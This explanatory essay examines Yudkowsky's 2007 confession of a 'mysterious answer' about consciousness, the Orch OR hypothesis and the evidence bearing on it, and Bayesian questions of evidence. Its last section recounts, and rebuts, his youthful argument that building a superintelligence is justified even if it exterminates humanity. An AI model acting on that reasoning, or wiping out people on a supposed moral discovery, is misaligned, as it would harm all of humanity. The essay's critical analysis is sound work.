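# Eliezer Yudkowsky's "My Wild and Reckless Youth" (2007) and the errors in his early thinking about AI

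## What does the post confess, and what was the mistaken theory?

*My Wild and Reckless Youth* is a short autobiographical essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and errors of reasoning. He published it on 30 August 2007 on Overcoming Bias, a blog to which he and the economist Robin Hanson both contributed. In 2000 he had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit, where in 2006 he drafted *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, a chapter on how known flaws in human judgment might distort thinking about catastrophes. In the 2007 essay he examines his own reasoning, and writes that his younger self carefully followed the usual rules of scientific thinking but still talked himself into a worthless theory.

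The essay came ten days into a run of nearly daily posts about explanations that explain nothing. GreaterWrong, a mirror of the site that later took over Yudkowsky's posts, lists "Fake Explanations" on 20 August, followed by "Guessing the Teacher's Password", "Fake Causality" and "Semantic Stopsigns". "Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions", which supplies the confession's central term, appeared on 25 August.

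His example there is vitalism, the old theory that living matter moves and grows because a special force, the élan vital, runs through it. The physicist Lord Kelvin held that life's influence on matter lay "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". Someone who asks why a hand moves and is told "élan vital" feels better informed, but still can't work out whether the moving hand will give off heat or absorb it, because the phrase fits either result. A Mysterious Answer is a supposed explanation that leaves its subject as puzzling as before.

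Yudkowsky gives four signs of a mysterious answer. It stops curiosity without helping anyone predict what will happen. It has no moving parts, only a substance or force whose behaviour nobody can break down further. The people who offer it take pride in ordinary science's failure to explain the phenomenon. And the phenomenon remains as wonderful and inexplicable after the answer as before.

One reader objected that, by Yudkowsky's own account, vitalism suffered a major blow when the chemist Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a product of living bodies, by ordinary chemistry. If an experiment could count against the theory, the theory must have ruled something out. Yudkowsky agreed in the comments that any Mysterious Answer, including his own, is vulnerable at least to the discovery of a non-mysterious explanation.

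### The confession

Yudkowsky writes that he was once a devoted follower of Traditional Rationality, his name for the informal rules people absorb from scientists' books and lives: be honest, make testable predictions, accept refutation. He did not yet know "the Way of Bayes", the practice of treating beliefs as probabilities and revising them by the rules of probability theory. Faced with a question that seemed mysterious, he devised a Mysterious Answer, which he calls by far the most embarrassing mistake of his life.

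He then declines to say what the answer was: "This I will not describe, for it would be a long tale and complicated." But he partly explains how he came to it. He knew Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, but not the conjunction fallacy, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had identified. People often judge a detailed story more probable than one of its parts, although adding details can't make a story more probable. He had been writing complicated thoughts in the style of the science books he read, without the evidence needed to establish each step. He tells beginners to avoid long chains of reasoning altogether.

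Yudkowsky says the only thing that needs saying about the theory is that the phenomenon was still a mystery to him after he invented it, which is the fourth sign on his list.

Yudkowsky declines to describe the theory, revealing only one of its predictions. He had expected "future neurologists to discover that neurons were exploiting quantum gravity", as the physicist Roger Penrose had suggested. This would require neurons to maintain a degree of quantum coherence, which researchers could look for and either find or not find. He thought this was the kind of bold prediction that science asks for. In most of the rest of the post, he argues that the rules he followed were inadequate because they didn't require him to ask whether the facts already known favoured his idea. He ends by admitting that his own Bayesian approach is also an imprecise art, but one grounded in mathematics and in experiments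 on how people actually think. He cautiously hopes this might be enough for a discipline that gets answers right and does not merely lead its followers into new mistakes.

The post never states what question the theory was meant to answer, but the mention of Penrose suggests it was about consciousness. A year later, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky gave more detail. He recalled believing in 1997 that no computation could give rise to conscious experience, so it had to involve new physics that the brain uses but cannot understand. He thought this probably involved quantum mechanics, and perhaps also tiny "closed timelike curves", paths through spacetime that loop back into their own past. This version also shows the third sign, since it puts the answer beyond the reach of human concepts. It fits poorly with his memory, in the 2007 post, of insisting that the theory was just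 physics like the rest of physics.

### Penrose's hypothesis

Penrose set out his view in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* and *Shadows of the Mind*. The view has a logical part and a physical part, and if the logical part fails, much of the motivation for the physical part is lost.

The logical half starts from Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains a true statement that the system cannot prove. The philosopher J.R. Lucas argued in 1961 that the human mind therefore cannot be a computer, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* recounts. Penrose's version, which Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* sets out step by step, is a proof by contradiction:

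1. Suppose that some formal system F captures all my powers of reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added statement that I am F.
3. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem F′ cannot prove that sentence. I have seen something that F′ cannot, so F did not capture my reasoning after all.

The second step is the weak point. In *Can computers become conscious?*, his 2016 reply to Penrose, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that he has no such insight into which systems are consistent. He guesses by trial and error, and nothing in Gödel's theorem stops a program from guessing in the same fallible way. Alan Turing had already given much the same reply. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, develops the refutation into general theorems and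 concludes that Gödel's results alone do not show that the mind is more than a machine. By Aaronson's account, Penrose proposed in 2016 to set the Gödel argument aside and rely on one from evolution, which holds that natural selection gave people a general capacity for understanding and assumes the disputed point, that understanding is not algorithmic.

Suppose all the same that Penrose is right. A computer can, as far as anyone knows, simulate the known laws of physics as closely as one likes, so the brain must be using physics that nobody has yet found. Penrose looks for it where quantum theory meets gravity. In quantum theory a particle can be in a superposition, a combined state of being here and being there. Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, summarise his proposal: each branch of the superposition curves spacetime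 differently, and the strain makes the superposition collapse into one branch. The expected lifetime is

t = ħ / E_G

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. The more mass is in two places at once, the sooner the collapse. Penrose dislikes the label "quantum gravity" for this, Aaronson reports, and prefers "gravitized quantum mechanics", because he expects quantum theory itself to change.

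Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, proposed that these collapses happen in the brain's microtubules, hollow protein cylinders about 24 nanometres across that serve as scaffolding inside cells. According to his joint theory with Penrose, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), consciousness depends on coordinated collapses in these tubes. In *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*, McQueen (2023) goes through the original calculations. Hameroff and Penrose set t to 25 milliseconds to match a 40-hertz rhythm that neuroscientists associate with consciousness. The formula then requires about 2 × 10^10 molecules of tubulin, the protein that makes up the tubes, spread over some 20,000 neurons.

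Coherence in neurons would require all of those molecules to remain in a single joint superposition until gravity ended it. But any passing ion or water molecule that bounces off differently depending on the branch carries away a record of where the molecules are. This destroys the superposition, a process physicists call decoherence.

### What became of the prediction

In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999, published in a journal in 2000), the physicist Max Tegmark calculated how long quantum superpositions could last in the brain. If a neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, about a million sodium ions would be both inside and outside a membrane some ten nanometres thick. A single collision is enough to reveal an ion's position, so the superposition would fail a million times faster than it would with one ion. Tegmark found that it would last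 10^-20 seconds given collisions with ions or water, and 10^-19 seconds given the pull of nearby ions. For microtubules, he considered an electrical kink travelling along the tube in two places at once, and found 10^-13 seconds. The relevant brain processes take 10^-3 to 10^-1 seconds. That gap is ten orders of magnitude or more, so the superpositions would probably still end too soon to matter even if most of his inputs were wrong.

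In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński accepted Tegmark's conclusion about neurons but disputed the one about microtubules. They objected that Orch OR involves proteins whose atomic nuclei shift by roughly the width of a nucleus, not a travelling kink. That shift is some seven orders of magnitude smaller than the separation Tegmark had assumed. In his formula, decoherence time is inversely proportional to the separation, so this correction alone multiplies the time by about ten million. They also said that his formula wrongly makes coherence last longer as temperature rises. With further changes to the treatment of electric charge, they reached 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds, still hundreds of times too short for a 25-millisecond collapse. To close the gap, they supposed that gel-like phases of the protein actin order the water around the tubes and shield them,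 which might give 10^-2 to 10^-1 seconds. The reply shows that Tegmark's figure was not calculated for Orch OR, but its own final figure rests on a conjecture about water, not on a measured coherence time.

In 2014, Penrose and Hameroff began to allow much faster collapses, for instance at 10^-7 seconds, as Ma and Wang describe in *Quantum theories of consciousness* (2026). Coherence then need not last nearly as long, but by the same formula about 10^15 tubulins must take part. The theory also favours microtubules with one type of lattice, while mouse brain tissue contains mostly the other. The review *Quantum effects in the brain* (2019) suggests that such evidence may count more against Orch OR than decoherence does. The theory's supporters answer that a minority of microtubules with the right lattice could be enough.

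The supporters do have experimental evidence. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, found that rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took longer to pass out under the anaesthetic isoflurane. Michael Wiest (2025), the senior researcher on that study, calls the effect large in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, and adds evidence that networks of microtubules emit light cooperatively, a quantum effect, at room temperature. The rat result is good reason to think that anaesthetics act partly through microtubules, but it does not show that they do so by disturbing a quantum state, since nobody measured one. The optical results do concern quantum behaviour, but of energy from absorbed light, not of displaced mass. Ma and Wang also note that most of these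 results come from preparations outside the living brain. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* argues that evidence of this kind justifies measuring coherence in microtubules directly.

Physicists have also tested the gravitational half. In one family of models, collapse jostles charged particles and makes them radiate. Donadi and colleagues looked for that radiation with a germanium detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy and found no convincing excess. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, several of whom ran the original experiment, explain in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (2026) why this result does not rule out Penrose's idea, although some readers thought it did. The radiation follows from equations of motion that the physicist Lajos Diósi wrote down. Penrose gives a lifetime for a superposition but no equations of motion, so his criterion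 predicts no radiation and remains untested. If Orch OR borrows Diósi's equations, a 25-millisecond collapse would need 4 × 10^17 neurons, according to a calculation McQueen reports, far more than the roughly 10^11 in a human brain.

The young Yudkowsky's prediction has neither come true nor clearly failed. He thought that one either observes coherence or does not, but in practice the theory has left enough details open to accommodate each unfavourable result.

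Even a successful theory might not have resolved Yudkowsky's original complaint. Aaronson asks why consciousness should become less mysterious if the brain turns out to solve uncomputable problems, since a machine that could do so seems just as robotic as one that couldn't. Ma and Wang object similarly that Orch OR has no rule linking a particular collapse to a particular experience, such as the redness of red. Wiest replies that a single quantum state spread across the brain would at least explain why experience is unified. Ma and Wang allow that this is some progress, but most of the mystery would remain.

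### The post's place among his writings

In the collected essays, the 2007 post belongs to "Mysterious Answers", the group on fake explanations. It is not part of the later autobiographical series "Yudkowsky's Coming of Age", though the two are easy to confuse. The site's index for that series, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (2017), lists twelve other posts.

| Date (2008) | Post |
|---|---|
| 15 September | My Childhood Death Spiral |
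| 16 September | My Best and Worst Mistake |
| 17 September | Raised in Technophilia |
| 18 September | A Prodigy of Refutation |
| 19 September | The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth |
| 23 September | That Tiny Note of Discord |
| 24 September | Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth |
| 25 September | My Naturalistic Awakening |
| 26 September | The Level Above Mine |
| 30 September | The Magnitude of His Own Folly |
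| October | Beyond the Reach of God |
| October | My Bayesian Enlightenment |

An older list on the LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* page includes eleven of these posts and also omits the 2007 post. The page links to a "coming_of_age" tag, but it is unclear from the lists whether that tag was ever applied to the 2007 post.

The 2007 post contains nothing about AI. Yudkowsky made the connection on 19 September 2008, in "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth". He wrote that the mysterious question had been "not only consciousness", and that his more embarrassing error was taking a mysterious view of morality. He had used that view to argue for creating a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human one. He waited to disclose this until he had finished a series of posts on the nature of morality, because he wanted readers to have no doubt that his 1997 self had been wrong.

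## Why did following the rules of science not prevent the mistake?

Yudkowsky's explanation in "My Wild and Reckless Youth," as reprinted on Read the Sequences, is that the rules he followed did not require a reason to believe his theory before anyone tested it. The theory was falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be false. He also avoided mysticism, insisted that his answer was physics like any other, and was honest with himself about what it predicted. He credits these habits with eventually getting him out of the mistake.

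Calling the theory physics did not help, because accepting it gives a person no better idea of what to expect of a conscious mind. Yudkowsky explained this in *Do Scientists Already Know This Stuff?* (2008). The theory does have implications for neurons, including that no computer simulation should reproduce their behaviour. But it adds no new expectations about why a brain thinks "I think therefore I am" or why red looks the way it does, which is what he wanted to explain.

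Yudkowsky complains that the rules would have let him spend thirty years on the idea, as long as he tested it in the end and accepted the result. (*When Science Can't Help*, his 2008 retelling, gives ten years.) Science as a whole copes well when one person's theory fails, because everyone else moves on, but that person has lost the years. He credits a reader, Nick Tarleton, with the best summary of the problem. Scientists don't condemn a colleague for testing a bizarre hypothesis, because they don't trust their elders to decide which hypotheses are worth testing. That rule is deliberately lax because it governs what a community permits, and an individual who uses it to decide what to believe can believe almost anything.

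### The missing likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival is true. Yudkowsky takes "I don't know" as the rival and asks why anyone believes a hypothesis today if it doesn't already have a favourable ratio over that.

In *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* (2005), Yudkowsky compares probability to a lump of clay that a theorist must divide among the possible outcomes. Putting more clay on one outcome means taking it from another. Someone who knows nothing spreads the clay evenly, and so does someone whose theory fits every outcome equally well, so no observation can favour that theory over ignorance.

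A theory can do better than ignorance without being precise. Suppose it assigns 80% probability to one answer to each yes-or-no question, where ignorance assigns 50%. If eight of ten answers are right, the likelihood ratio in favor of the theory is 0.8^8 × 0.2^2 / 0.5^10, or about 7. If forty of fifty are right, it is about 15,000.

The 2007 post contains no numbers, so the following ones are purely an illustration. Bayes' rule in its simplest form is

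odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

If the quantum theory starts with odds of 1 to 999, a probability of 0.1%, and the known facts about consciousness are just as probable whether the theory is true or false, those facts leave the odds unchanged. Suppose neurologists then discover coherence in neurons, and this discovery is 100 times as probable if the theory is true as if it is false. The odds rise to 100 to 999, a probability of about 9%. His bold prediction has come true, but the theory is still probably false. If the known facts had favoured the theory by 20 to 1, the same discovery would have raised its probability to about 67%.

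Counting theories gives the same answer. If one of a thousand such theories is true, it passes its test, but about ten of the 999 false ones also pass by luck. Barnes (2022), in *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, records a similar criticism, that philosophers commit the base-rate fallacy when they infer a theory's truth from its successful predictions without knowing what share of proposed theories are true.

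These figures also imply how confident he should have been before any test. If coherence is certain when the theory is true and has a 1% chance when it is false, its overall chance is about 1.1%. Yudkowsky writes that he *expected* neurologists to find coherence, but on these odds he should have thought it very unlikely that they would.

A ratio of 1 may even be too generous to the idea. Tegmark based his estimate for neurons on ordinary facts about ions and membranes rather than a new experiment, so some existing physics already counted against at least the simplest version of the idea.

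### Long chains of reasoning

Arithmetic supports Yudkowsky's advice to avoid long chains of reasoning. If an argument has ten steps, and each is 90% likely given that the earlier ones hold, the whole argument has about a 35% chance of holding (0.9^10). With fifty such steps, the chance is about 0.5%. To keep a ten-step argument at 90%, each step has to be about 99% likely, which gives some idea of what he means by steps "pinned down overwhelmingly".

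The 1997 version of Yudkowsky's theory, as he later recalled it, needs at least four steps: no computation produces experience, some unknown physics therefore does, that physics involves quantum gravity, and neurons make use of it. If each step has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 66%. If each has a 50% chance, it is about 6%.

People often fail to notice that adding details lowers a story's probability, an error called the conjunction fallacy. They tend to judge how likely a story is by how closely it resembles what they consider typical, which psychologists call the representativeness heuristic, and extra details can improve the resemblance. In 2008, Yudkowsky gave the example of a scientist who describes life in 2050 to a journalist in great detail.

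Two participants in a LessWrong discussion, *What is wrong with "Traditional Rationality"?*, denied that the conjunction fallacy exists. They suspected that the subjects had understood the questions differently from the experimenters, and objected that Tversky and Kahneman had designed the problems to bring out errors. Another participant answered that designing them this way is a sensible way to find out whether people judge by resemblance, though it gives a poor estimate of how often they go wrong in ordinary life. Whoever is right about the experiments, a long argument can't be more probable than its least probable step.

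The advice is still hard to follow. One commenter on the post was amused to find it in a book of more than 2,000 pages. Another took it to mean that people should break a long argument into parts and check each one separately, which seems more useful. Splitting an argument does not change the multiplication, but it lets people strengthen each step before relying on the next, as mathematicians do with lemmas.

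### Do known facts count as evidence?

The most doubtful part of the diagnosis is the statement that, in traditional science, "retrospective predictions don't count". A retrospective prediction is an already known fact that a hypothesis would have predicted. One of the post's readers asked, "Who told you that?" and pointed to Einstein and Mercury. Mercury's closest point to the Sun shifts by 5,600 arcseconds a century, but Newtonian physics gave 5,557. Einstein's general relativity accounted for the difference, and physicists counted this strongly in its favour even though astronomers had known about the discrepancy for decades.

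Yudkowsky knew of such cases. In *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* he had pointed out that Darwin began by explaining what naturalists had already seen. Newton's theory, too, was generally accepted long before its first impressive advance prediction, the discovery of Neptune in 1846. He called the demand for advance prediction "a moral custom and not a theorem", which scientists follow so that nobody can adjust, after the fact, what a theory was supposed to predict. The sentence in the 2007 post therefore probably describes what he believed when he was young, not his considered view of how scientists behave.

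He could have picked up the belief from respectable sources. In his 1988 paper *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, the philosopher Patrick Maher lists Leibniz, Charles Peirce, Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn among those who held that a fact confirms a theory less strongly if people knew the fact before anyone proposed the theory. John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes disagreed.

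Facts that support a theory less strongly still support it, however. The young Yudkowsky's rule is closest to what philosophers call the null support thesis, that a theory gains no support from facts its author built it to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives Ronald Giere's argument for the thesis, which is that such facts could not have refuted the theory. Colin Howson replied with a simple counterexample. Someone draws a large number of tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and finds that a certain fraction are black. They then propose that about the same fraction of all the tickets in the urn are black. The hypothesis comes straight from the data, yet the data support it very well.

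A coin example from Maher helps explain why a successful prediction seems so impressive. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another calls all 100 tosses in advance, also ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person far more about the last toss, because 99 lucky guesses in a row are much harder to believe than some reliable method. Marc Lange changed the example so that the tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. Anyone can then see the pattern, so it hardly matters who predicted and who watched. In these examples, advance prediction seems valuable mainly as a sign that something connects the parts of a theory when one cannot see the connection directly.

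Keynes's objection comes closest to Yudkowsky's own. Keynes thought that a person who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason for it, and that this reason, not the timing, gives the later success its weight. If the hypothesis is "merely a guess", proposing it first adds nothing. The young Yudkowsky made his prediction in advance, but by his own later account he had no other reason for it.

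Checking a theory against known facts can also mislead. One commenter mentioned investors who find a strategy that would have worked on thirty years of market data, but that fails as soon as they use it. John Worrall argues that when a scientist uses a result to set an adjustable number in a theory, the result supports that version of the theory only if there is independent support for the theory's core. Hameroff and Penrose chose their original collapse time to match a brain rhythm, so on Worrall's account the rhythm doesn't support the idea that gravity produces consciousness.

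There is also a difficulty on the Bayesian side, which the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in 1980 as the problem of old evidence. For a hypothesis h and evidence e, Bayes' rule is

p(h | e) = p(e | h) × p(h) / p(e)

and e supports h if p(h | e) is greater than p(h). But a person who already knows e gives it a probability of 1, whether or not h is true. Both p(e | h) and p(e) are then 1, and p(h | e) equals p(h). Taken literally, the formula gives known facts no power to support anything, which is exactly the rule that Yudkowsky pins on traditional science.

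Howson's answer is to use the probabilities a person would have had without knowing e. Yudkowsky took a similar view in 2005. He held that how probable a hypothesis makes an observation is a fixed property of the hypothesis, so it doesn't matter when the observation was made. This seems right, but it requires people to estimate how strongly they would have expected something they know happened. Yudkowsky admits that people do this badly, which is why scientists ask for predictions in advance. The young Yudkowsky mistook this safeguard against cheating for a complete account of evidence.

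### Would something else have stopped him?

The person who started the LessWrong discussion of "Traditional Rationality" thought that Yudkowsky didn't need Bayes, because ideas from Peirce, Popper and Alfred Korzybski, who coined "the map is not the territory", should have been enough. A follower of Popper agreed, and said that no Popperian would spend thirty years testing a silly idea, because they would first criticise it as an explanation and drop it when it failed. Others replied that Yudkowsky meant the popular version of Popper that scientifically literate people absorb, not the philosopher himself. The Popperian was unconvinced, because Yudkowsky had named Popper elsewhere and described his philosophy as falsificationism.

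Both sides have a point. Peirce and Popper are weak support for the objection, since Maher lists both as favouring advance prediction over known facts. But someone in the habit of criticising an explanation before testing it would have caught an answer that left its subject as puzzling as ever. It is harder to say whether most scientifically minded people lack that habit, because Yudkowsky never identifies "Traditional Rationality" with a text or a group, and one reader could not picture it "without using straw".

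A commenter raised a second objection when LessWrong readers reread the old posts in 2011, which was that Yudkowsky had no research supervisor. A supervisor would have asked a graduate student who wanted to work on quantum neurology what the first step was, what publications were likely, what the chance of a job afterwards was, and how likely the project was to succeed. The last question is close to asking for the prior odds. The commenter admitted that such careerism also pushes researchers towards work that is easy to publish and of little use, but thought it a higher standard than falsifiability alone.

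Yudkowsky had already answered a version of this in *Do Scientists Already Know This Stuff?*. He admitted he had missed the usual apprenticeship, but he saw trained scientists making the same errors as "Eliezer18", his name for himself at eighteen. His main example was Penrose, a world-class physicist. Yudkowsky supposed that Penrose's teachers, too, had asked only for testable hypotheses and had never warned him about Mysterious Answers. As far as Yudkowsky could tell, there was no standard warning against them.

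This is thin evidence, because Yudkowsky was guessing at what Penrose's teachers had told him. A reader with research training replied that apprentices do learn a stricter rule, which is to stay close to known mechanisms and to hypotheses that resemble earlier successes. That rule would have excluded Eliezer18's theory, and many scientists the reader knew dismissed Penrose's on the same grounds. It would also exclude many revolutionary ideas. Penrose's case shows that training does not restrain everyone, least of all someone with an established reputation, but one can infer little from it about what a supervisor would have done with an unknown eighteen-year-old.

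Another complaint from 2011 was that nobody in the story calculates anything. A person can ask whether the evidence favours an idea without having heard of Bayes' theorem, and the commenter doubted that Yudkowsky had worked out a single ratio. The complaint is fair, though the formula may still have been useful in prompting the question, and Yudkowsky himself calls his approach an imprecise art. But he also writes of "only one correct probability estimate given the evidence", and several readers pointed out that this requires one correct starting point, which Bayes' rule does not provide. One of them described a believer who assigns zero probability to every world in which Christianity is false and then follows the rule perfectly. Likewise, if Eliezer18 had started out giving the quantum theory a 50% chance of being true, a ratio of 1 would have left him at 50%. He could have learned from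 the Bayesian test that the facts gave him no reason for his confidence, but not how confident he should be.

*Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, written by someone who ran a reading group on Yudkowsky's collected essays, argues that Yudkowsky's remedy was itself faulty. It claims that he pays lip service to experiment but draws firm conclusions from thought experiments, which should prompt real tests and never change beliefs by themselves. One reply was that experiments are excellent where they are possible, but do not determine which hypotheses to test. Another was that picking one hypothesis from countless alternatives already means treating it as more probable than most.

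Yudkowsky held the quantum theory in 1997, and twenty-nine years later physicists still have not settled whether microtubules sustain the coherence that Penrose and Hameroff's version needs. If he had waited for a decisive experiment, nearly all of the thirty years he complained about would have passed without one. He argues in *When Science Can't Help* that scientists rarely stay wrong for long on questions they can test quickly, and that careful reasoning matters most on questions they can't.

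Yet nothing obliged him to believe the theory while he waited. A commenter on the 2008 comparison with Penrose said that proposing the hypothesis was fine, and that the mistake was to take its side while the question was open. An experiment by Tversky and Ward Edwards, which Yudkowsky describes in *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, shows how easily people confuse proposing a hypothesis with believing it. Volunteers guessed the colours of cards in a random sequence, 70% of them blue and the rest red. Even with a nickel for each correct guess, they chose blue only about 76% of the time, as though they could predict when a red card was coming. Guessing blue every time is right 70% of the time, while guessing 70% blue and 30% red is right only 58% of the time. Yudkowsky saw nothing wrong with looking for patterns, since the volunteers could have noted their guesses privately and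 kept betting on blue until a pattern proved reliable.

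## What did he get wrong about AI?

Yudkowsky could have wasted years of work on a wrong theory of consciousness. A wrong theory of morality was more dangerous because he planned to rely on it to build a superintelligence. In his autobiographical posts of September 2008, he traces that plan to attitudes he held before he had any careful argument for it.

His account of his errors begins with his admiration for intelligence, which he describes in *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008). When he questioned his parents' Judaism as a boy, they told him that logic has limits and that experience matters more. He decided that anyone who played down intelligence didn't understand it. In 1996 he came across the idea of the Singularity, the transformation of the world that would follow once smarter-than-human minds were created, and knew at once that he would spend his life bringing it about. His admiration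 for intelligence then reinforced itself until he believed that even the speed of light would be no barrier to a superintelligence.

When someone asked Yudkowsky how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he dismissed the question as denial. He had used his intelligence to work out his own code of ethics, and nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation and betrayal, to a chimpanzee. He concluded that superintelligence implied "supermorality". The chimpanzee example is a fair reason to think that some moral reasoning takes intelligence, but a person can understand the puzzle perfectly and still choose betrayal.

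He also refused to define intelligence. As he explains in *My Best and Worst Mistake* (2008), AI researchers often defined it as something easy, such as logical reasoning, then wrote a simple program that did it and announced success. He wanted a mind powerful enough to take stars apart for raw material, and feared that a definition would distract him from that goal. He had also seen projects fail because their designers insisted on simple, elegant mathematics, and concluded that no neat equation could describe real intelligence.

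He calls this one of his best mistakes because, expecting no simple answer, he spent years reading cognitive psychology, neuroanatomy and evolutionary biology instead of building his first idea. It was also one of his worst, because "informal" can mean low standards. His error was to draw firm conclusions from words he could not yet define. He doesn't think he should have forced a definition early, since someone who knows nothing of atoms does better to call fire "that orangey-bright thing" than to invent a false account of it.

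### Technology and refutation

At nine, Yudkowsky read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a reply to predictions of famine and exhausted resources. He writes in *Raised in Technophilia* (2008) that he grew up seeing history as a long contest between the people who gave the world steam engines and vaccines and the people who tried to stop them. He presumed that anyone who said technology has risks as well as benefits wanted applause or hoped to regulate it out of existence.

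In 2008 he still thought this suspicion was largely justified, and cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year but causes at least 20,000 to 120,000. One reader objected that the estimate leaves out the quack medicines that nobody tries to sell because regulators would reject them. Another pointed out that an unsafe steam engine could kill a few dozen people at most. This point matters more for AI, because a good record with such machines is weak evidence about a technology that could kill everyone.

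Yudkowsky first realised that humanity might not survive during an argument in 1997 or 1998 about molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of machines and materials atom by atom. Other enthusiasts said that defence against nanotechnological weapons would be easy, citing unassailable diamond walls. He answered that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon, and that people could not even secure their computer networks. But he didn't go back over the conclusions he had reached when he thought the future was safe. He still believed that people must develop AI at full speed, but now his reason was that it had to arrive before nanotechnology.

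He was good at this kind of refutation, and titled his next post "A Prodigy of Refutation", but he used the skill on other people's views. He asked whether the evidence forced him to believe a view he disliked, but only whether it allowed him to believe one he liked. He thought of science as a way to settle disputes between people who each argue for their own position, so he left it to others to attack his.

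### The argument that building must be right

By 1997, on his later account, he wanted an argument that nobody could escape. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, which Read the Sequences reprints, gives it roughly like this:

1. Nobody knows whether life has any meaning.
2. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero, so this possibility cannot favour one act over another.
3. People can therefore always act as if life has a meaning, even though they don't know what it is.
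4. Humans are still arguing about what it is, so the problem is probably too hard for them.
5. A superintelligence could solve it, so people should build one.

He answered the fear that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity by arguing that either this would be the right thing to do or nothing is right, in which case building the superintelligence wouldn't be wrong either.

Call the probability that life has meaning m. The expected value of an act, the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities, is then

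m × (its value if life has meaning) + (1 − m) × 0

The second term is the same for every act, so it drops out of any comparison. Suppose, as an illustration, that m is 0.1, that building a superintelligence is worth 10 if life has meaning, and that waiting is worth 0. The expected value of building is then 1 higher than that of waiting. A smaller m shrinks this margin but never reverses it, so someone could be almost certain that life is meaningless and still feel obliged to build.

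Changing only the values in the meaningless case gives these results:

| Values if life has no meaning | Expected value of building | Expected value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Both acts worth 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both acts worth 100 | 91 | 90 |
| Building worth −5, waiting worth 0 | −3.5 | 0 |

Yudkowsky himself points out that a utility of 100 for every option cancels out of a decision just as well as a utility of 0. By the same argument, people could ignore the possibility that everything is equally meaningful. The arithmetic is still correct, but he had misunderstood utility, picturing it as a sort of stuff that a meaningless world would lack. Utility numbers only express preferences between outcomes, so adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing.

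The −5 weakens the argument more. It applies if people's wish to live still counts even when life has no deeper meaning, and if building threatens their lives. The meaningless case then no longer cancels out, and building is the better choice only if m exceeds one third.

The 10 is also doubtful, because Yudkowsky reached it by assuming that a superintelligence would discover what is right and then do it. He thought "should" was inherently compelling, so any mind that worked out what it should do would do it. He also assumed, without noticing, that whatever compels every possible mind is what people mean by "right". Without these assumptions, a superintelligence might wipe out humanity even though doing so is wrong. His reply to people who feared extinction left out this possibility. Suppose that, if life has meaning, there is a 60% chance that the superintelligence acts rightly, for a value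 of 10, and a 40% chance that it causes a loss of 20. Building it is then worth −2 in the only case he thought worth considering.

### The same wager in philosophy

Philosophers discuss a similar wager about moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. Brian Tomasik states the wager with the same formula in *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails* and mentions that Yudkowsky held a version of it in 1997.

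In *Against the Normative Realist's Wager* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tests such reasoning with an imaginary deal. An angel will give you a hundred dollars if there are facts about what one should do that can't be reduced to facts about the natural world. If there are none, she will burn you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive. Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that such facts exist, and that nothing matters if they don't. The wager implies that you should accept, because the deal is worth a dollar on average and the burning counts for nothing.

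Carlsmith thinks people should refuse and leave some probability that things matter in a purely natural world. Even nihilism, the view that there are no facts about what anyone should do, doesn't require indifference. A nihilist can still care about the children, and most people would.

Building a superintelligence is much like taking Martha's deal. Carlsmith suggests that if moral facts exist independently of human minds, one might expect AI systems to agree on them, as they would on mathematics. If there are no such facts, there is less reason to expect a superintelligence to arrive at anything humans value, so much of the danger lies in the case that Yudkowsky's calculation ignored.

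Tomasik allows that the wager may work for someone who cares only about moral truth, and the young Yudkowsky described himself in nearly those terms in a mailing-list message of December 1996. If human lives have no objective meaning, he wrote, then "ethically speaking" he didn't care whether superintelligences ground people up for spare atoms. But Tomasik argues that caring only about moral truth is itself a personal choice, and he doubts that anyone would stick to it if moral truth turned out to require something monstrous.

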